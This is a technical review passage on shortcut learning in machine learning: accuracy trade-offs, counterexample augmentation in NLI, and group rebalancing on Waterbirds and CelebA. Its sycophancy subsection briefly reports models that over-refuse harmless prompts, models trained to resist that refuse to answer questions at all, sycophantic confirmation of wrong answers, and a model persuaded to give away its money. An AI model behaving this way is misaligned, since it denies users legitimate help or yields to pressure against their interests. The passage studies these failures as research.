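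These results show that a loss can sometimes be avoided, but not that a particular developer can avoid one, because an input can contain enough information to determine the answer without the model being able to work it out. The loss depends on how reliably the model, given its training data, can use the core evidence. If the model gets the right answer from that evidence 80% of the time and the cue is right 90% of the time, dropping the cue will lower accuracy, even if a linguist would find every sentence clear.

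### When there is too little training data

Khani and Liang proved that a cue can be useful even when the core evidence is free of noise and fully determines the answer. They studied linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Their smallest example has two core features, a and b, and one training example:

- **Target:** 2a + 2b
- **Cue:** a + αb, where α is some fixed number
- **Training example:** a = 1 and b = 0, so the cue is 1 and the target is 2

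Many sets of weights fit this one example, and the regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, it puts a weight of 2 on a and 0 on b. With the cue, it puts a weight of 1 on a and 1 on the cue, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since the cue equals a + αb, the model with the cue predicts 2a + αb.

The right weight on b is 2. The model without the cue gives it 0 and the model with the cue gives it α, so removing the cue increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. The training data contained no information about b, and in that range the cue happened to supply a useful guess. If α is negative or greater than 4, removing the cue reduces the error.

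#### Why a balanced dataset isn't enough

A cue can help or hurt a model even if it is unrelated to the target in the training data. Khani and Liang showed this with an example that has four core features. The target is the first feature plus the third. The cue is the first two features minus the last two. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a target of 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a target of 0. The cue is 1 both times, so it can't distinguish the targets, but the solution with the smallest weights still gives it a weight of 1/3.

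The table compares the resulting errors with those of a model trained without the cue. The first two test inputs come from Khani and Liang, and the last two use different core features with the same models.

| Test input | Cue | Target | Error with the cue | Error without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
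| (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

Removing the cue helps on the first pair of test inputs and hurts on the second, even though both pairs have the same cues and targets as the training data. Khani and Liang proved more generally that for almost any set of cues and targets, balanced or not, removing the cue reduces the error with some core features and increases it with others. Label balance therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on the cue or how much accuracy would be lost by removing it.

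They also proved that removing one cue can increase reliance on another. In an example where two cues both equal 1 in the only training input, the model gives each a weight of 2/3. If one is removed, the other's weight rises to 1. Something similar happened when the task was to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities and the cues were earrings and hair colour. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick, the hard cases for the earrings cue, from 37.0% to 33.3%.

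In another experiment, Khani and Liang found that removing a cue had less effect as the training set grew. They joined pairs of handwritten digits and trained a network to name the left one. The cue was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's label 90% of the time. With 1,000 training examples, removing the cue lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on the rest. The experiment probably understates the effect of removing the cue completely, because the right digit's image stayed in the input and the network could still pick up part of the cue from it.

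#### The same trade-off with more data than parameters

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) found a trade-off even when training examples outnumber parameters. In their setup, the target depends only on the core features and random noise. To measure reliance on the cue, they pair it with unrelated core features, for instance by putting a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. They then calculate how closely the model's output still follows the original label.

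Without a penalty on large weights, the model's reliance on the correlated cue is zero on average. Developers often add such a penalty to make a model less sensitive to noise in the training data. But the penalty also shrinks the weights on the core features, and the correlated cue partly compensates. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with a large enough dataset and some conditions on the features, the penalty that minimizes error on data like the training set lies in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and increases with the penalty. Lowering the penalty from that level to reduce reliance therefore raises that error. The increase is small when there are far more examples than features, because the model without a penalty is already close to the best possible.

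They also showed that one type of very large non-linear model behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer sets none. This built-in penalty depends on the ratio of input features to training examples, so more data reduces it. This may explain why an ordinary two-layer neural network in their experiments kept relying on the cue even with almost no explicit penalty.

Together, these results support a weaker form of the argument. When data are limited, a cue can improve in-distribution predictions even if the core evidence determines the answer, but the benefit should shrink as the model learns to use that evidence better.

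### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

If shortcuts improve in-distribution accuracy, the models that do best in distribution should sometimes do worse out of distribution. Most large comparisons have instead found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that those studies had compared too narrow a range of models.

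Teney and colleagues' main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which a model has to detect tumours. They retrained the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The in-distribution differences were small, so they also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to use different features. These classifiers covered a wider range and clearly showed out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose, though in one region both rose together.

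The inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is easy to miss. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together. In-distribution accuracy was then almost the same for every model, while out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) also found that a shortcut makes the relation between accuracies on different subgroups moon-shaped instead of linear.

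These results show that the trade-off occurs with real data, but not that it is unavoidable. Teney and colleagues proved that adding a cue to a linear model can improve its in-distribution predictions while making its out-of-distribution predictions worse. But the proof assumes that the core features leave part of the target unexplained and that the cue carries information about that part, which is essentially the second premise of the argument above. They also note that on Camelyon17, methods with extra knowledge of the task beat their best models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The inverse relation therefore describes what one way of training can achieve, and a better method may improve both.

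A developer who keeps the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy may discard the ones that rely least on the shortcut. The validation set used to choose between models therefore needs to include hard cases.

### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can also make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy move in opposite directions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on coloured digits until the networks fitted every label, including deliberately corrupted ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and answer. Networks that did better in distribution also did better out of distribution when there was little label noise, but did worse when there was a lot.

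A larger experiment used satellite images, with a shortcut that linked the region to the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and found three patterns:

- **Clean labels, fully memorised:** the two accuracies rose together.
- **Noisy labels, fully memorised:** one rose as the other fell.
- **Noisy labels, not fully memorised** (for example because training stopped early): the two rose together, though less closely than with clean labels.

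The shortcut was present in all three, so it wasn't enough by itself to cause a trade-off here. The paper's explanation is that a model can't fit a wrong label using core evidence, so it has to use irrelevant features, and its predictions then change when those features do. A larger dataset may therefore not help. In the paper's simulations with linear models and noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grew too.

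Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 in the satellite experiment, far more noise than a carefully labelled dataset would contain, so the effect will often be weaker in practice. But bad labels are easier to rule out than most other causes. Before accepting a drop in accuracy on easy cases as an unavoidable result of removing a shortcut, a developer can recheck a sample of the training labels and test whether stopping training earlier makes the drop smaller.

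## Adding counterexamples: which labels and how many

A developer adding counterexamples has to decide how many to use and whether to add other examples with them. Every counterexample to the overlap rule is labeled "not implied", so a set made only of counterexamples may teach the model to give that label to every pair with high word overlap, which is wrong on the easy cases.

### Swapping subjects and objects

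Min and colleagues trained BERT models that gained 45 points on hard overlap cases and lost 19 on easy ones. They were testing McCoy and colleagues' explanation for BERT's failure, which was that BERT has learned the grammar but training on MNLI does too little to make the model use it. If that is right, adding a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to others.

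They made the examples from MNLI's own sentences. A program found simple subject-verb-object sentences and swapped the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original sentence was the premise, the swapped one the hypothesis, and the label was always "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent. It also lists separate results for passives, which are one of the five constructions in each half of the overlap test.

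| Swapped pairs added | MNLI | Hard overlap | Easy overlap | Hard passives | Easy passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 28 | 96 | 1 | 100 |
| 101 | 84 | 46 | 93 | 4 | 99 |
| 405 | 84 | 71 | 77 | 29 | 67 |
| 1,215 | 84 | 73 | 77 | 13 | 67 |

The first 101 pairs raised hard accuracy by 18 points and lowered easy accuracy by 3. The next 304 raised hard accuracy by another 25 points and lowered easy accuracy by another 16. The last 810 barely changed either average. Most of the change therefore came between 101 and 405 pairs, but three sizes are too few to show where in that range the losses began.

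The 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, could have such a large effect because they are overlap pairs, and MNLI has only 2,419 of those, of which 11% are hard cases. Adding swapped pairs raised the share of hard cases among overlap pairs to 14%, 24% or 41%, depending on how many were added. This share is a better guide to how much the training data has changed than the added pairs' share of the whole dataset.

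The improvement spread to constructions that the added pairs did not target. With 1,215 swaps, BERT's accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on hard cases with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. This supports the idea that BERT already had much of the grammar but training on MNLI did little to encourage its use.

Passives were the exception. Accuracy on the easy ones fell from 100% to 67%, although the added data contained no passives. The model may have learned a new shortcut from the swapped pairs. In every such pair, the nouns change places between premise and hypothesis and the answer is "neutral", so a model can fit them by assuming that the premise does not imply the hypothesis whenever the nouns change places. This rule is wrong on easy passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It doesn't help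 on hard passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", because the nouns stay in order. With 1,215 swaps, BERT answered "entailment" correctly on 67% of easy passives and incorrectly on 87% of hard ones, as it would if it partly relied on such a rule.

Noun order can't explain the whole loss. Accuracy also fell by 28 points on pairs like "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors", where the nouns stay in the same order. Some of the loss may come from wrong labels in the added data. If the buyer met the seller, the seller almost certainly met the buyer, but the program labelled such pairs "neutral" as well.

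### Adding both labels

Turning a sentence into the passive preserves its meaning, which gives an implied pair, while making the verb passive but leaving the nouns in place gives a non-implied one. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" implies "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", but not "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos". Min and colleagues combined both kinds of passive with the swaps, then randomly discarded half of the examples so that the mixed set was no larger than the others.

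| 405 added examples | Hard overlap | Easy overlap | Hard subsequence | Easy subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 71 | 77 | 25 | 84 |
| Swaps and passives | 64 | 92 | 13 | 96 |

On the overlap cases, hard accuracy was 7 points lower with the mixed set and easy accuracy was 15 points higher, which raises the break-even share of easy cases from 69% to 90%. That would be a good tradeoff for most uses.

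The design can't show that the implied examples (the passives) were responsible, because the mixed set also contained only about 200 swaps, and using fewer swaps would have reduced the loss on easy cases anyway. Interpolating between the results for 101 and 405 swaps suggests that 200 swaps alone would give roughly 54–59% on hard cases and 85–88% on easy ones. The mixed set did better than both estimates, so the passives may have helped. But this is weak evidence, since the mixed result averages only five runs and the curve between 101 and 405 swaps may not be smooth. A clean test would add passives to all 405 swaps.

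The type of example mattered as well as its label. Adding 1,215 passives and no swaps gave 39% accuracy on hard overlap cases when all the passives were non-implied, 29% when all were implied and 31% when the set had both, all well below the 73% from swaps. Adding passives did not help even on hard passives, where accuracy was 1%, compared with 13% after adding the same number of swaps.

Min and colleagues suggest that the word "by" is the cause, because a model may learn to attend to word order only when it sees that marker. Another possible reason is that a passive hypothesis contains words that its active premise lacks, including "by", so the pair doesn't fully show the overlap cue and is weaker evidence against the rule. The results for another kind of swap fit this explanation. Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise and swapped the nouns only in the hypothesis, so the two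 sentences usually had fewer words in common. Using 1,215 of these examples gave just 44% on the hard cases. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label had no reliable effect.

### Constructions missing from the added data

In half of the 30,000 examples that McCoy and colleagues added to MNLI, the first sentence implied the second. After training with these examples, BERT got every part of HANS right without losing accuracy on MNLI. The results for the other three models show that this outcome depends on the model as well as the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

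| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | Hard overlap after | Hard subsequence after | Hard constituent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4 | 66.0 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". No amount of data can fix that, and training on the counterexamples lowered its MNLI score by 6.4 points. SPINN learned nearly all of the counterexamples and still lost 3.1 points, so being able to fit them was not enough to prevent a loss. ESIM and BERT each gained 0.3 points, which is too little to mean much.

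BERT's perfect scores came from templates it had seen in training. To find out what happens on unseen ones, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out three easy and three hard templates and testing the model on those six. Over the five experiments, this covered all thirty templates. Averaging their results for BERT gives:

| | Trained on MNLI only | Template left out of the added data |
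|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 12% | 56% |
| Easy cases | 98% | 73% |

So there was a large trade-off after all, even though the added data was perfectly balanced between the two labels. It was also very uneven. BERT scored at least 94% on ten of the fifteen easy templates but below 50% on the other five:

| Premise | Implied hypothesis | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | 100 | 0 |
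| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | 100 | 3 |
| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. | The judges saw the athlete. | 98 | 20 |
| The actor and the professor shouted. | The professor shouted. | 98 | 38 |
| The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. | 99 | 43 |

The first row is the earlier case, where every passive in the added data was non-implied. Splitting the labels evenly across the whole set doesn't help if one construction always has the same label.

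When the added data contained the easy conjunctions but not the hard ones, BERT's accuracy on the hard ones fell from 39% to 8%. But leaving out one kind doesn't always reduce accuracy on it. When the added data contained the hard conjunctions but not the easy ones, accuracy on the easy ones rose from 77% to 100%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons, a construction that doesn't appear in HANS. In one pair, the first sentence says that the cat is not nastier than the dog, and the second reverses the animals. On short sentences, adding the full set of 30,000 examples raised hard accuracy from 28% to 73% and left easy accuracy at 100%. On long sentences, hard accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy can therefore improve on hard cases of an unseen construction without falling on easy ones, but the label balance alone is not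 enough to predict which constructions will lose accuracy.

### When number and label skew change together

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, studied how adding more and more counterexamples affects a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Their main training set was Quora Question Pairs, where word overlap alone correctly classifies almost 80% of the examples. Their counterexamples came from PAWS, where the two questions in each pair use nearly the same words but most pairs are not duplicates. After ordinary training, BERT correctly classified 96.9% of the duplicates in PAWS (the easy cases) but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates (the hard ones).

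Researchers set aside 2,500 PAWS pairs for training, added them to the Quora data in increasing amounts, and tested each model on the remaining 10,000 or so. As they added more pairs, accuracy rose on non-duplicates and slowly fell on duplicates. Training on the same data with a loss-based debiasing method made both changes larger.

Each portion of counterexamples added many more "not duplicate" labels than "duplicate" ones, so the number of examples and the label skew grew together. Either could have caused the decline in accuracy on easy cases. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need to vary the number of examples and the mix of labels one at a time, holding the other fixed. PAWS contains some duplicates, so a smaller balanced set would have been possible.

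With all 2,500 pairs, Utama and colleagues measured 71.63% overall accuracy for BERT on the PAWS test set. That figure is hard to interpret because most of the set is non-duplicates, so a model could score well above 50% by always answering "not duplicate".

A newer experiment on refusals has a similar problem. Some language models refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains a model to separate these from truly toxic requests. It uses 250 harmless but toxic-looking prompts throughout and varies the number of toxic ones from one to five per harmless prompt. Two to three worked best. With fewer, the model didn't learn to separate the two kinds, and with more, the toxic prompts dominated training. Because the total number of prompts changed with the ratio, this is weak evidence that the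 same ratio would work best in a set of a different size. The result also comes from a single small model.

### What share counterexamples need

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, kept the size of the training set fixed and varied only the share of counterexamples, from 0 to 100%. The set had 5,000 examples for questions answered with a phrase from a passage and 4,000 for multiple-choice questions. They trained BERT with five seeds at each share and looked for the share at which easy and hard scores were equal.

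| Shortcut | Share of counterexamples at which easy and hard scores met |
|---|---|
| Look for the answer in the first sentence | 70% |
| Choose the option with a word that often marks correct answers | 80% |
| Choose the option with the most words in common with the passage and question | 90% |
| Look in the sentence most similar to the question | Easy scores higher at almost every share |
| Choose the only phrase of the right type, such as a date | Easy scores higher at almost every share |

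Adding counterexamples beyond the meeting point lowered accuracy on easy cases. Because the total number of training examples was fixed, each extra counterexample also replaced an easy example, so the model had fewer easy examples to learn from.

Shinoda and colleagues found that the shortcuts models learned most readily needed the fewest counterexamples. They trained models on questions that every shortcut could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve. The result is surprising because Lovering and colleagues had earlier found, on simple grammatical tasks, that cues which are easier to extract need more counterexamples. The two results may be compatible, since Lovering and colleagues measured how many counterexamples it took to make the error on hard cases low, while Shinoda and colleagues measured how many it took for that error to match the error on easy cases.

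Equal scores on easy and hard cases are a questionable target. A question about a date is harder when the passage contains several dates, even for a reader who uses no shortcut. If hard cases are more difficult in themselves, a model that has completely abandoned the shortcut will still do better on the easy ones. Raising the share of counterexamples until the scores match would then overcorrect. The persistent gap in the last two rows may reflect this difference in difficulty rather than a shortcut that is unusually hard to remove.

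These shares of 70–90% are also much higher than the 24–41% of overlap pairs at which hard and easy accuracy were nearly equal in the MNLI experiment. One likely reason is that a swapped pair differs from an ordinary overlap pair in almost nothing but the feature that decides the answer, while the existing questions that Shinoda and colleagues used differ in many other ways.

The effect of targeted examples is easiest to see by comparing them with the same examples without the cue. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) taught an image classifier a shortcut by adding a faint square to the corner of every automobile picture. Adding the square to pictures of other objects then changed 33.5% of the model's predictions. To correct this, they trained the model further on 10, 50 or 200 images. About half showed other objects with the square and the correct label, and the rest showed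 automobiles without the square. They trained control models on the same images with no squares.

| Images | Predictions still changed by the square: counterexamples (%) | Same images without the square (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 24.8 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 25.7 |

Increasing the number of added images made no difference when they lacked the square. Adding 50 images with the square removed most of the shortcut, raising accuracy on automobiles without the square from 48.3% to 80.5%. Another 150 raised it by only 4 more points. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same training to models that had never learned the shortcut, none lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

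Two design choices probably limited the damage. The added images broke the link in both directions by including squares without automobiles and automobiles without squares, and each training pass also included 5,000 ordinary images. But these measurements leave out automobiles with the square, the easy cases here, so they can't show whether accuracy fell on those.

### Training language models to resist users

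The choice of labels matters just as much when developers train language models not to give in to pressure. The heuristic is to adopt whatever answer the other party proposes. A case is easy if that answer is right and hard if it is wrong. A developer who trains only on hard cases rewards the model for keeping its own answer every time.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared this one-sided training with training on both outcomes. They had two language models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and in the turns that followed, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. In some of these replies, a model that was right resisted a wrong suggestion, and in others, a model that was wrong accepted a correction.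 The first kind was more common, so they discarded some of it for the balanced version. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Training | Hard: wrong answer proposed | Easy: right answer proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| | Resisting only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| | Both | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| | Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
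| | Both | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| | Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| | Both | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only on resistance lowered each model's accuracy on the easy cases by about 40 points or more. The largest model didn't improve on the hard cases either, though its results varied a lot between seeds and some runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. Training on both outcomes raised accuracy on the hard cases by 26 to 35 points. Mistral lost 6 points on the easy cases, and the Llama models lost none.

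A test that included only pressure to change correct answers would have missed this. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the 70B models "Are you sure?", accuracy dropped by 33 points for the original model and by only 0.4 points for the model trained only to resist. But the resist-only model's accuracy was 43.9% before the question, compared with 73.1% for the original.

In the same study, the probabilities that an 8B model trained on both outcomes assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer. This makes sense because neither "always resist" nor "always accept" fits two-sided training data, so the model has to compare the answers.

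Much of the later work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, still uses training examples in which the user is always wrong or always right. In the training pairs of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the user's preferred answer is always wrong. The researchers measured how often models chose the user's suggestion and how well they did without one, but neither score shows whether a model still accepts a correct suggestion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains models on arithmetic problems in which the user is always right and the model confirms it. These models learn to confirm wrong answers too.

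Other researchers have started to test whether models accept correct suggestions as well as resist wrong ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hesitant suggestion of the right answer. Models trained with its method accepted the suggestion 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers warn that simply teaching a model to be sceptical can make it reject the truth. For audio models, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) used a training set with 3,750 examples of misleading feedback and 1,250 of corrective feedback, but defined success mainly as resistance to misleading feedback.

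The result can depend on the limit on reply length as well as on the balance of the training data. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts the correct answers that a model abandons when challenged and the wrong ones that it corrects, and finds that the trade-off between them depends on how much the model may write before answering. A developer comparing two training sets should therefore set the same limit in both tests.

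#### Similar results on other tasks

One-sided data causes similar failures elsewhere. *EnvSimBench* (2026) trains language models to simulate the software environments in which other models practise. A model trained only on actions that changed something never gave the right feedback for actions that failed or had no effect. For these actions, it correctly predicted 96% of the time that nothing would change, but it reported success because it had never seen an error message in training. Adding the missing cases helped. The best mixture also matched the source data's proportions of simple and complex changes, so including equal numbers of each outcome wasn't enough.

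In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always tried to persuade someone and almost never declined a request. This unintentionally made the model less likely to refuse. When other models tried to persuade it to give them its money, it gave away 83.5%, compared with 12.4% before fine-tuning.

Adding the other kind of example need not weaken the correction. *GGC* (2026) trains a model to repair faulty database queries. When the researchers added queries that were already correct, accuracy rose from 98.27% to 98.80%.

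A mixture doesn't always remove the trade-off. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trained a counselling model on pairs of better and worse replies, and varied whether the worse replies gave in to the client or confronted them. Across five mixtures, the score for keeping to the goal of the session fell from 0.518 to 0.400, while the score for responding to the client's feelings rose from 0.532 to 0.607. No mixture improved the second score without lowering the first. The three intermediate mixtures had only one run each, but the pattern suggests that some pairs of goals may conflict in a way that right and wrong answers to a trivia question don't.

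### A rule for choosing labels and numbers

No experiment here gives a ratio or a number that will work for every task. Together they do support a procedure:

1. Write counterexamples that fully show the cue, and pair each one with an example that has the same cue and construction but the opposite answer. For the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", that means adding both "The actor paid the judge" (not implied) and "The judge paid the actor" (implied). Check the balance within each construction, not just over the whole set, and include constructions in which noun order gives different answers.
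2. Start with equal numbers of the two labels. Change the ratio only if validation results on easy and hard cases give a reason to, and keep the total fixed while doing so.
3. Add a small batch first, around 100 examples for a task like MNLI, then increase it in steps. Count how many examples with the cue the training data already contains, since a batch that is tiny compared with the whole dataset may be large compared with those.
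4. After each step, apply the exchange formula with the share of easy cases expected in use. Stop when the latest step costs more than it adds.
5. Leave some constructions out of the added data entirely, with both labels, and measure easy accuracy on them. Repeat the training with several seeds and at least two different selections of added examples.

The fourth step can change which set a developer chooses. Suppose 70% of the overlap cases in use are easy and the HANS accuracies carry over. Adding 101 swaps would then raise accuracy on overlap cases by 3.3 points, while adding 405 would lower it by 0.4. A developer who looked only at accuracy on hard cases would choose the 405 swaps. The mixed set of 405 would raise accuracy on overlap cases by 8 points, even though it leaves the model less accurate on hard cases than 405 swaps do.

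## Rebalancing the data already in hand

Good counterexamples take work to write, and for photographs they may be impractical. A developer can instead change how often the model sees the examples it already has. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 sentence pairs with these invented counts:

| | Implied | Not implied |
|---|---|---|
| Full word overlap | 900 | 100 |
| Less overlap | 100 | 900 |

The labels are balanced overall, with 1,000 pairs each, but a model that uses only the overlap is right 90% of the time. The developer has to balance the labels within each row so that the overlap no longer helps predict the answer.

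The simplest way to rebalance the data is to discard pairs at random until every cell has 100, which leaves 400 of the 2,000. The developer can instead keep all the data and either show the model each of the 200 rare pairs nine times as often as each common one (repeating) or multiply the loss on each rare pair by nine (upweighting). The two methods are equivalent on average, and both make the rare 10% of the data supply half of the training signal. The earlier formula gives the weighted dataset an effective size of about 720 pairs. That is more than the 400 left after discarding, but a large model may memorise the rare pairs and still rely on the overlap everywhere else.

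The overlap also stops being informative if the cells are unequal but the ratio of labels is the same in both rows. Cutting only the bottom-right cell, from 900 to 11, would give a ratio of about nine to one in each row and leave 1,111 pairs. But 90% of them would be labelled implied, so the model would learn to favour that answer whatever the overlap.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on rebalancing uses two image tasks from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The model has to tell whether the person is blond, and gender is the cue because very few of the men are blond.

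| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

A group is one combination of label and cue. Papers usually report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Discarding images until all groups are the same size leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, less than 5% of each dataset.

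In CelebA, balancing the blond and non-blond labels overall would make gender a more useful cue. In the original data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both. Discarding non-blond people at random until the two labels are equally common raises those shares to about 65% and 11%. The best guess then depends on gender, and guessing from gender alone is right 71% of the time.

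### What helping the worst group costs

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with repeating (which they call upweighting) and with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Repeating sets each group's influence before training, based on the group's size, whereas group DRO adjusts it during training. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the example's group.

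Their third task was MNLI with a different cue. The cue was negation words such as "never" in the hypothesis, which usually go with the contradiction label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Average | Worst group | Extra share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | |
| | Repeating | 95.1 | 88.0 | 7% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 11% |
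| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.9 | 47.8 | |
| | Repeating | 92.9 | 83.3 | 5% |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 5% |
| MNLI (negation) | Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 | |
| | Repeating | 81.2 | 64.8 | None |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 11% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. In Waterbirds, 95% of that data is easy cases, so the fall in average accuracy mostly reflects a loss on those.

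The last column adapts the break-even share to these figures, assuming that a user's inputs resemble the training data except for an extra share from the group on which ordinary training was least accurate. The new training raises overall accuracy when that extra share is larger than the one shown. The shares shown are upper limits, because the new model may do better on that group than its own worst-group score. Every method here loses between 1.4 and 3.5 points on data exactly like the training set, but a fairly small extra share from that group is enough to offset the loss.

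Repeating examples lowered both scores on MNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, so equalising the groups changes the whole training set to correct for a cue that rarely appears.

Group DRO works only if something stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. The network had fitted nearly every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting the groups made little difference. Adding a strong penalty on large network weights raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% with group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% with ordinary training. Stopping training early had similar effects.

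Even then, small groups had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by giving small groups extra priority. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they made the correction too strong, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse, so its strength needs tuning on validation data from every group.

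### Why large models can defeat upweighting

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on CelebA and upweighted the rare groups. The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the largest networks, which fitted every training image, scored below 40%.

Discarding data reversed this pattern. A large network trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 88.7% for the small upweighted network, so discarding nearly all the data did not lower it in that comparison.

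Their explanation is that a model able to fit everything tends towards the solution that needs the least memorising. In the invented dataset, a model that follows the overlap has to memorise 200 exceptions. If the core evidence settles only 80% of the pairs, a model that follows it has to memorise the other 400. Following the overlap therefore needs less memorising, and upweighting doesn't change either number. After discarding, the overlap rule still has 200 exceptions but the core evidence has only about 80, so the model now tends towards the core evidence.

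They proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In simulations, large models did badly on the worst group only when the common groups were much bigger than the rare ones and the cue was less noisy than the core evidence. When the groups were the same size, large models did better than small ones.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding examples can also help when the data include many extreme values. Some classifiers place their boundary according to the most extreme examples, and a bigger group tends to contain more of them. Making the groups the same size removes the bigger group's advantage.

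### Discarding and repeating compared

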